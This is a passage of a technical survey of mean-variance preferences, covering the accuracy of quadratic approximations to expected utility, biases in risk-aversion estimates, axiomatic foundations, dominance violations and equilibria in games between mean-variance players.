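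Vassalos, Dillon and Childs later reviewed the economic literature on tests of the location–scale condition in *Empirically testing for the location–scale condition*. They think verifying the condition would clearly validate a mean-variance approach. However, these tests can only reject the condition, not verify it.

### How good is the approximation?

Even if the condition fails, a function of mean and variance may come close to expected utility. The usual approximation is the expansion around the mean that also lies behind Pratt's formula for the risk premium:

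E[u(y)] ≈ u(μ) + ½σ²·u''(μ).

For logarithmic utility, this formula gives all six prospects in the earlier table a certainty equivalent of 96.59, which ranges from about 3 too low to 7 too high. The errors shrink quickly as the risk gets smaller. If the standard deviation is 4 instead of 40, the two skewed two-payoff prospects have certainty equivalents of 103.920 and 103.926, and the formula gives 103.923 for both.

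Haim Levy and Markowitz tested the formula on historical returns in 1979. They treated each past distribution of returns as a prospect, calculated its average utility and its approximate value, and measured the correlation between the two across all the prospects. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reports these correlations for logarithmic utility:

| Returns used | Correlation |
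|---|---|
| 149 investment companies, annual | 0.997 |
| 97 individual shares, annual | 0.880 |
| The same 97 shares, monthly | 0.995 |
| 19 random portfolios of five or six shares, annual | 0.998 |

Diversification and short holding periods improve the fit because they make extreme returns rarer. Levy and Markowitz also tried five power functions, including the square root, and six exponential functions of the form −e^(−b(1 + R)), where R is the return. For the investment companies, the correlation was at least 0.997 for every function except the exponentials with b = 3, 5 and 10, where it was 0.949, 0.855 and 0.447.

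They dismissed the case b = 10 as pathologically risk averse. Such an investor prefers a sure return of 10 per cent to a gamble with equal chances of no return and an unlimited gain. But a person with constant relative risk aversion of 10 has the same preference, since 1.1^(−9) is 0.42, which is less than one half. Some economists use values this high to explain the returns on shares, so the case matters more than their dismissal implies.

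The 1979 test is also limited because it compares a finite list of prospects, whereas an investor can mix assets in endless proportions. In *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984), Kroll, Levy and Markowitz therefore extended the comparison to all portfolios that satisfy the standard constraints, measuring success by a ratio of expected utilities. In a comment with the same title, Pulley (1985) objected that this ratio is arbitrary and that a good measure should be the same for all utility functions that give the same rankings. Pulley had earlier compared the optimal portfolios directly in *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* and found that in many cases the two methods gave virtually identical portfolios.

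Measuring the loss in certainty equivalents answers Pulley's objection, because they do not depend on the scale of u. Paul Samuelson suggested this measure, and *Risk-Return Analysis* (Kritzman, 2014), a review of a book by Markowitz and Kenneth Blay, describes a calculation that uses it. The calculation covers American and foreign shares, American bonds, private equity and property. Three of these asset classes had clearly non-normal returns. On a portfolio of 100 million dollars, choosing by the approximation rather than the true utility function cost an investor with logarithmic utility 50 dollars a month. The loss was 222 dollars for square-root utility and 19 dollars for a more cautious investor with relative risk aversion of 2. These losses are tiny relative to the portfolio, but none of the three investors was very risk averse.

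Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, reviews half a century of such work and finds it "generally supportive", with some unanticipated caveats. On this view, mean-variance analysis requires only that a careful choice from the efficient frontier approximately maximises expected utility for many different risk averters, even if returns are not normal and utility is not quadratic.

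Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, supplies the newest evidence. Because risk-free wealth, around which Whelan expands u, does not depend on the portfolio, the second-order problem has an exact solution. For one risky asset with mean excess return m and standard deviation s, the investor puts a share

m/[ρ(s² + m²)]

of risk-free wealth into it, where ρ is relative risk aversion. With several assets, the solution is proportional to Markowitz's portfolio, as mentioned earlier.

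Whelan then adds the third-order term, which accounts for skewness, and applies both rules to monthly American returns from July 1926 to February 2026. With equities and government bonds, the extra term increases total risky investment by 8 to 14 per cent, depending on ρ, but raises the equity share of that investment only from 40.2 per cent to at most 41.6 per cent. With ten industry portfolios, the total rises by 3 to 6 per cent and individual weights change by at most about 4 percentage points. In these data, skewness therefore affects how much people invest in risky assets more than how they divide that investment among them.

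Both rules are approximations, and neither need equal the true optimum. For the logarithmic investor in the earlier fair-coin example, with m = 0.05 and s = 0.25, the true optimum is 83.3, while Whelan's second-order rule gives 76.9 and the third-order correction gives 85.6. Whelan also assumes that relative prudence equals relative risk aversion plus one, which holds for logarithmic and power utility. Whelan says it holds for exponential and quadratic utility too, but the two measures are equal for exponential utility, and prudence is zero for quadratic utility.

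### Where the approximation fails

Large losses cause the most serious errors. Suppose a fund sells insurance against market crashes, so that an investor's wealth of 100 becomes 105 with probability 0.99 and 5 with probability 0.01. The mean is 104 and the standard deviation is only 9.95. For logarithmic utility, the mean-variance approximation gives a certainty equivalent of 103.5, but the correct figure is 101.9. An investor who relied on the approximation would wrongly choose the fund over a safe return of 3 per cent. If the crash left nothing, the approximate value would hardly change, but expected logarithmic utility would be minus infinity.

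Borrowing has a similar effect because it brings wealth closer to zero in bad years. Markowitz cites work by Robert Grauer showing that the approximation can do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios. The studies of investment funds provide little evidence about such portfolios or about poor farmers, whose harvests are most of their wealth. *Rational Mean-Variance Decisions for Subsistence Farmers* re-examines the approximation for these farmers, on the grounds that their risks are large and that earlier tests had concentrated on domestic financial securities.

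Options are a less clear case. Walter Hlawitschka found in 1994 that the mean-variance approximation worked well for portfolios of ten call options with a tenth of the money in Treasury securities, although many people believe mean-variance analysis cannot handle options because their payoffs are not linear in the price of the underlying share. A simple calculation suggests why the approximation worked. Suppose an investor with wealth 100 keeps 10 in cash and spends 90 on calls, each equally likely to expire worthless or pay 2.4 times its price.

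| Options held | Approximate certainty equivalent, u = ln y | Exact certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Ten independent calls | 113.2 | 112.4 |

With one call, final wealth is either 10 or 226, a range far too wide for the approximation. Ten independent calls rarely all expire worthless. Real calls on shares are not independent, since many expire worthless in the same bad market, so holding several diversifies less than in this example.

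A kink in utility breaks the approximation in another way. The earlier person's marginal utility is 3 below a wealth of 100 and 1 above it. The toss between 64 and 144 has a mean of 104, where u'' is zero, so the formula implies no risk premium. But the toss is worth only 89.3 to this person.

Otto Loistl strongly criticised the approximation in 1976 but, according to Markowitz, had mistakenly entered a gain or loss of 30 per cent as 30 instead of 0.3. Markowitz also reports that some versions of the approximation, including the expansion around the mean, did well for logarithmic utility on the real returns of the German and Japanese stock markets in the twentieth century, which included extreme falls. The expansion around a return of zero did not do well on these data.

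Expected utility also fits laboratory choices better than a simple mean-variance rule. *Comparison of Mean-Variance Theory and Expected-Utility Theory through a Laboratory Experiment* (Morone, 2007) used data from 53 people who answered the same 100 questions in each of five sessions. Each question offered two lotteries over payoffs of −25, 25, 75 or 125 pounds. After a penalty for extra parameters, expected utility fit better for at least 47 of the 53 people in every session. For more than half of them the difference in fit was below 5 per cent, but for roughly a tenth to a fifth the mean-variance rule made more than two and a half times as many wrong predictions as expected utility did. The experiment tested only a weighted sum of mean and variance, so more flexible functions of the two might fit better.

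### Biased estimates of risk aversion

An approximation that is good enough for choosing a portfolio may still give a poor estimate of someone's risk aversion. Conniffe and O'Neill (2012), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Variation in Reported Estimates of Risk Aversion*, examine a method that Irwin Friend and Marshall Blume and many later economists used. If an investor puts a share p of wealth into a risky asset with mean excess return m and standard deviation s, the method estimates relative risk aversion as

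ρ = m/(p·s²).

The published estimates they cite range from −142 to 11. Some of this variation reflects different data and definitions of wealth, but part could come from the formula, which treats S/σ as absolute risk aversion at the mean, a shortcut criticised earlier.

The shortcut is exact for exponential utility with normal returns and for quadratic utility. Samuelson showed that it is also approximately correct for distributions he called compact, where the standard deviation is small and the mean excess return is of the order of the variance. In other cases, the error depends on the shape of the distribution, as in the earlier examples of a coin toss and a rare large loss. The next table adds two smooth distributions and gives the estimate S/σ as a multiple of the true k under exponential utility.

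| Shape of the prospect | kσ = 0.5 | kσ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (fatter tails) | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gumbel (positively skewed) | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Fat tails make a person look more risk averse than they are, and positive skewness makes them look less so. For a logistic distribution with kσ = 1, Conniffe and O'Neill calculate an error of 22 per cent, but their series is inaccurate for risks this large, and the exact figure is 28 per cent. Their errors of 3 to 41 per cent for Nasdaq returns assume that utility depends on the percentage return itself. If utility depends on final wealth, the same returns imply an error well below 1 per cent.

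Rare crashes can bias the estimate of risk aversion much more. Suppose an asset gains 10 per cent with probability 0.95 and loses 80 per cent otherwise, relative to a safe asset. An investor with logarithmic utility, whose relative risk aversion is 1, puts 68.75 per cent of wealth into it. The formula estimates that risk aversion at 2.1, compared with 0.96 for the fair-coin asset with m = 0.05 and s = 0.25.

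With lognormal wealth and constant relative risk aversion, the corresponding estimate, μS/σ, is

ρ/[1 + (1 + ρ)σ²/μ²],

which is always below the true ρ. Conniffe and O'Neill suggest that this could explain a puzzling simulation by Narayana Kocherlakota, in which the Friend and Blume method produced an average estimate of 1.8 although the true value was 13.7. Kocherlakota had pointed to overestimated variances instead. Skewness can explain only part of the gap unless the risks are enormous. If the standard deviation of wealth is 20 per cent of its mean, the formula gives 8.6, and it falls to 1.8 only when the standard deviation reaches 67 per cent.

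## Can mean-variance preferences be justified without expected utility?

The argument for the location-scale condition never needed expected utility. Finkelshtain and Bar-Shira point out that, when the condition holds, a function of mean and standard deviation can represent any preferences that some utility index U represents. U simply gives better prospects higher numbers and need not average anything. As long as U depends only on a prospect's distribution, the earlier one-line proof still works, with

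V(σ, μ) = U(μ + σX).

Under rank-dependent utility, for example, a person weights outcomes by their rank as well as their probability, and usually gives extra weight to the worst ones. Changing μ or σ never changes the order of the outcomes, so each value of X keeps its weight and the person acts like an expected utility maximiser with a different seed variable. If u is concave, the identity E[u'(y)·(X + S)] = 0 therefore holds under the new weights. The indifference curves are still convex, and S still falls as μ rises if absolute risk aversion is decreasing.

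The curves no longer start flat, however. If someone with logarithmic utility gives the worse side of a fair coin a weight of 0.6, then S = (σ + 0.2μ)/(μ + 0.2σ), which approaches 0.2 as σ falls to zero. The logarithmic investor who held 83.3 of an asset that gains 30 or loses 20 per cent now holds none of it. With a linear u, the same weights give the earlier rule μ − 0.2σ.

### Axioms for every distribution

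A more ambitious defence is to derive mean-variance preferences over all distributions from axioms. These cannot include the full independence axiom, since that would allow only quadratic utility. In *Mean-Variance Utility*, Nakamura (2015) credits Pollatsek and Tversky with the first such system, which represents preferences by a weighted sum of mean and variance. He notes, however, that one of their axioms refers explicitly to means and variances.

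Epstein (1985), in *Decreasing Risk Aversion and Mean-Variance Analysis*, formulated postulates of decreasing absolute risk aversion and proved that only mean-variance functions satisfy them. According to Nakamura, the proof assumes that preferences are smooth. The postulates are strong. In the version for constant risk aversion, someone who is indifferent to an independent gamble when the rest of their wealth is one random amount must also be indifferent to it when the rest is any other random amount.

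For a mean-variance person, adding the gamble changes the mean and variance of every prospect by the same amounts, because the means and variances of independent risks add. If this change leaves the person indifferent at one prospect, it must do so at every prospect. The indifference curves are therefore parallel straight lines when variance is on the horizontal axis, and the person ranks prospects by μ − θσ² for some positive θ. This condition singles out μ − θσ² only among mean-variance functions, since exponential utility also satisfies it.

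Löffler (1996), in *Variance aversion implies μ-σ²-criterion*, considers an investor who can combine and scale up traded portfolios, including a riskless asset. Löffler proves that strict variance aversion and a preference for more of the riskless asset imply mean-variance preferences. Suppose variance aversion means preferring the smaller variance whenever two portfolios have the same mean. If preferences are also continuous, two portfolios X and Y with the same mean and variance must be equally good. If the investor preferred X, they would still prefer it after a tiny increase in its variance without changing its mean, but variance aversion would then require them to prefer Y.

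Nakamura keeps independence, but only for prospects with the same mean. Two further axioms do most of the work:

- At any level of wealth, a zero-mean risk is exactly as good as its mirror image, in which gains and losses change places.
- Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person wins or loses a fixed sum, and one of two prospects accompanies each result. The person wants the prospect with the lower mean to accompany the win, and is indifferent if the means are equal.

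Within each group of equal-mean prospects, independence implies expected utility with some function u. The first axiom makes u symmetric around the mean, and the second makes it quadratic, so the prospect with the smaller variance is better. Certainty equivalents then let us compare prospects across groups. Each group has its own quadratic, and these need not combine into one utility function for all prospects.

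Further conditions determine the form of V:

| Additional condition | Form of V |
|---|---|
| Trade-offs between mean and variance are consistent with a sum (the Thomsen condition) | f(μ) − g(σ²) |
| Sure changes in wealth do not affect attitudes to risk | μ − g(σ²) |
| In addition, scaling a risk scales its risk premium | μ − θσ |
| Random changes in wealth do not affect attitudes to independent risks | μ − θσ² |

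These axioms are hard to accept as requirements of rationality. Nakamura's first axiom requires indifference between a prospect that pays 24 with probability 0.2 and 124 otherwise, and its mirror image around 104, which pays 184 with probability 0.2 and 84 otherwise. But someone with logarithmic utility values them at 89.29 and 98.26 respectively. The second axiom requires indifference between the two lotteries that define prudence.

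### Why independent noise leads to variance

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, use only three axioms for the certainty equivalent C(X) of a prospect X:

1. The certainty equivalent of a sure amount is that amount.
2. A mean-preserving spread never raises the certainty equivalent.
3. If X and Y are independent, C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

They prove that a certainty equivalent defined for every prospect with finite moments of all orders satisfies these axioms if and only if C(X) = μ − θσ², where θ ≥ 0.

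The second axiom seems too weak for this, because a larger variance at the same mean does not always come from a spread, as the prospect that pays 81 or 196 showed. But Pomatto and colleagues show that if X and Y have the same mean and X has the smaller variance, there is an independent risk Z that makes Y + Z a mean-preserving spread of X + Z.

To see why, take a utility function u that rises linearly up to a level c and is flat beyond it. Other increasing concave functions are essentially mixtures of such functions. Someone who bears Z values an extra amount x at E[u(x + Z)], and the second derivative of this derived utility is minus the density of Z at c − x. If that density hardly changes as x ranges over the values of X and Y, derived utility is nearly quadratic there. The person then prefers the one with the smaller variance when X and Y have equal means. A wide normal distribution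 has such a density near its centre, but its density falls too steeply far out in the tails, so Z needs thicker tails. Pomatto and colleagues construct Z by adding thick-tailed noise, with small probability, to normal noise.

The rest of the proof has three steps. First, suppose X and Y have the same mean and X has the smaller variance. For a suitable Z, the second axiom gives C(X + Z) ≥ C(Y + Z). By additivity, we can subtract C(Z) from both sides, so C(X) ≥ C(Y).

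Second, suppose that X and Y have equal means and equal variances but that C(X) is greater by 1. The sum of n independent copies of X is then worth n more than the same sum for Y. Adding a small zero-mean risk to the first sum lowers its value by a fixed amount. If n is larger than that amount, the first sum is still worth more despite its larger variance, which contradicts the first step.

Third, the certainty equivalent of a zero-mean prospect is therefore a function f of its variance alone. The variances of independent risks add, so additivity requires f(v + w) = f(v) + f(w). Because f never increases, it must be linear: f(v) = −θv. Treating the mean as a separate sure amount completes the proof.

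The result depends heavily on which prospects the axioms cover. For bounded prospects, the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, −(1/k)·ln E[e^(−kX)], also satisfies all three axioms, as Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) note in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*. The requirement that every prospect with finite moments have a finite certainty equivalent excludes it. The logistic prospect from the previous section has finite moments, but its expected utility is minus infinity when k = 0.05. Anyone who considers such a prospect infinitely bad, or who thinks real payoffs are bounded, can keep exponential utility.

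Blier-Wong and colleagues therefore replace additivity with two axioms about coin tosses, which single out the mean-variance rule even for bounded prospects. Suppose two institutions toss a coin to decide which of two losses each will bear. The first axiom requires that some payment between them, agreed in advance and dependent on the toss, remove the risk added by the random assignment. If the losses average 10 and 30, for example, whoever draws the smaller loss pays the other 10. Both outcomes then have the same mean, so a mean-variance institution's risk is exactly the average of the two losses' risks.

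The second axiom, Equal-Mean Randomization, requires that a coin toss between two losses with the same mean be no riskier than the two losses are on average. Exponential utility violates it. With k = 0.05, a sure 104 has a certainty equivalent of 104, and an even chance of 64 or 144 has one of 77.50, so their average is 90.75. A coin toss between these two prospects has a certainty equivalent of only 86.65. Under the mean-variance rule, the coin toss has a certainty equivalent exactly equal to the average of the two that the rule assigns to the prospects.

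### The cost of giving up independence

If a person receives prospect A with probability p and prospect B otherwise, the overall variance is

p·σ_A² + (1 − p)·σ_B² + p(1 − p)·(μ_A − μ_B)².

The last term penalises uncertainty about which prospect will come, so people may not carry out their own plans. Under the rule μ − 0.0025σ², the toss between 64 and 144 is worth 100, so a person prefers it to a sure 99. Suppose a fair coin first decides whether they get anything, and they must choose between the two beforehand. A half chance of the sure 99 scores 43.37 and a half chance of the toss scores 43.24, so they plan to take the 99. Once the coin has landed in their favour, they prefer the toss. The independence axiom rules out this reversal.

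The other drawback of mean-variance preferences is that they can lead to dominated choices, such as refusing a free lottery ticket. Penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't prevent this. In a construction from *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (2018), a player who maximises μ − σ can receive 7 with probability 1/6 and 1 otherwise. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so μ − σ is −0.24 and the player prefers to receive nothing, even though every outcome is positive.

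Pomatto and colleagues prove that additivity makes this conflict unavoidable. If the certainty equivalent must respect first-order dominance instead of aversion to spreads, it has to be the mean. Their proof uses the theorem that whenever X has a higher mean than Y, some independent background risk Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. For example, someone with the rule μ − 0.01σ² scores an equal chance of winning 12 dollars or losing 10 at 1 − 1.21 = −0.21 and refuses it, whatever independent risk they already bear. But there is a background risk, with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars, that would make accepting the gamble the better choice for everyone who prefers more money.

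Mean-variance preferences conflict with dominance even without additivity. Nakamura reports that Peter Fishburn assumed indifference between prospects with the same mean and variance, added a dominance condition, and derived a rule that ranks prospects by mean and uses variance only to break ties. Borch's construction has the same implication. Blier-Wong and colleagues find that only risk neutrality satisfies both Equal-Mean Randomization and dominance.

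### How defenders reply

One reply is that mean-variance preferences are a separate model of behaviour and need not agree with expected utility. Dulleck and Löffler (2021) say this explicitly in *μσ Games*, and Ormiston and Schlee also treat the two as distinct models when they systematically compare the models' predictions for investors. This answers the complaint that mean-variance preferences do not follow from expected utility. It does not answer the objection that refusing free money isn't sensible, which relies only on preferring more to less. Dulleck and Löffler add that finance still uses the capital asset pricing model, which is based on mean-variance preferences, so people in finance evidently do not consider dominated choices a major problem. This shows that they tolerate the fault, perhaps because it rarely matters for diversified portfolios, but does not justify it.

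Another defence, from Pomatto and colleagues, is that mean and variance may be good guides to dominance for people with enough background risk. However, their theorems support using variance only when the means are equal. When the means differ, a suitable background risk makes the prospect with the higher mean dominant, however large its variance. The theorems therefore justify Fishburn's tie-breaking rule better than they justify trading off mean against variance.

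Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues instead changed the preferences themselves. Černý and colleagues describe the resulting monotone mean-variance utility as the smallest modification of Markowitz's that respects dominance. In effect, the investor may set aside any part of the payoff before applying the ordinary rule:

M(X) = the highest value of V(X − Y) over all Y ≥ 0.

In the earlier example, the rule μ − σ² wrongly ranked a prospect that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances above one that pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 with equal chances. The best policy is to set aside everything above 2.5, which leaves 1, 2, 2.5 or 2.5 in both cases, so both prospects now score 1.625. The dominated prospect no longer ranks higher, but the two are tied. Strictly monotone versions correct this.

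M(X) no longer depends only on the mean and variance of X, and it still violates independence. Setting money aside is equivalent to making the quadratic function behind the rule flat beyond its peak. M therefore belongs to a class for which Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that only exponential utility and risk neutrality satisfy independence for fair coins. In many continuous-time models where prices never jump, the monotone and ordinary versions give the same portfolio strategy, so using the monotone version matters most for investments that can suddenly gain a great deal.

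Another option is to replace the variance with a different measure of spread. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) gives axioms for rules that combine the mean with a measure of deviation and respect dominance. Neither the variance nor the standard deviation qualifies. If a prospect's score is instead its mean minus half the average absolute distance from the mean, raising one of its payoffs never lowers the score.

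### Games between mean-variance players

Players in a game can create new distributions by randomising, so a single location-scale family rarely covers their options. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to a player's actions, and in a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. Under expected utility, a player who is indifferent between two actions values any mixture of them equally, and many equilibria depend on this. If the player mixes them with probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance exceeds the weighted average of the actions' variances by p(1 − p) times the squared difference between their means. This extra variance lowers the mixture's value under the rule μ − (k/2)σ². Dulleck and Löffler conclude that a player following this rule mixes only between actions with the same mean and the same variance.

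For a game with two actions each, this gives a simple test. Suppose a player's first action pays a or b, depending on the opponent's choice, and the second pays c or d. If the opponent makes the first choice with probability q, equal means and equal mean squares require

q(a − c) + (1 − q)(b − d) = 0 and q(a² − c²) + (1 − q)(b² − d²) = 0.

Together these imply a + c = b + d, unless the two actions always give the same payoff. Matching pennies satisfies this condition. Each player shows heads or tails, and the matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Dulleck and Löffler prove that no other kind of zero-sum game with two actions per player has an equilibrium in which both players mix.

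With a small change to the payoffs, the game has no equilibrium. Suppose the matcher wins 2 when both coins show heads, and let k = 0.5. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.4, both of the matcher's actions have a mean of 0.2, but heads has a variance of 2.16 and tails only 0.96, so the matcher plays tails. If the probability is 0.462, the two actions score the same, but their means are 0.39 and 0.08, so mixing them adds variance, and an even mixture scores 0.006 less than either. The matcher therefore never mixes. The opponent's best reply to a fixed action is also a fixed action, and when both players use fixed actions, one of them always wants to switch.

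Brautbar, Kearns and Syed had already shown that the problem is general in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts* (2010), although Dulleck and Löffler describe their own article as the first to apply mean-variance theory to static games. If the payoffs of a two-player game are drawn independently from continuous distributions, there is zero probability that the game has an equilibrium in which either player randomises. The result also covers rules that use the standard deviation and a form of the Sharpe ratio. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (2015) is part of the research on how hard it is to compute whether such games have any equilibrium.

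Dulleck and Löffler claim that, in larger games, a player in equilibrium never mixes more than two actions unless the player's payoffs are constant. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. If the opponent plays each action with probability ⅓, each of the player's actions is equally likely to win, lose or draw, so all three actions, and any mixture of them, have the same mean and variance. Their proof considers only an opponent who mixes two actions.

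Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on who randomises. In a correlated equilibrium, a third party draws the actions and privately recommends one to each player, who then decides whether to follow it. Brautbar and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists for mean-variance players. In the modified pennies game, the third party can recommend heads to the matcher with probability 0.344 and, independently, to the opponent with probability 0.462. Each player then finds heads and tails equally good, so neither has a reason to disobey. The overall probabilities are the same as if the players had randomised their own choices, but each player judges only the risk that remains after receiving a recommendation. A similar equilibrium exists if the probabilities describe what each player believes the other will do, rather than deliberate randomisation.

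Other mean-variance functions can also make mixing attractive. Dulleck and Löffler give an example with a nonlinear V in which both players mix evenly, although players who cared only about expected payoffs would use probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If indifference curves are strictly convex in variance and mean, a player may prefer mixing a safe action with a risky one to playing either alone, despite the variance that mixing adds.

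Dulleck and Löffler suggest that a dislike of self-made risk could explain why people in some experiments avoid mixed strategies. But they also cite an experiment in which people randomised very often, so the evidence is divided.
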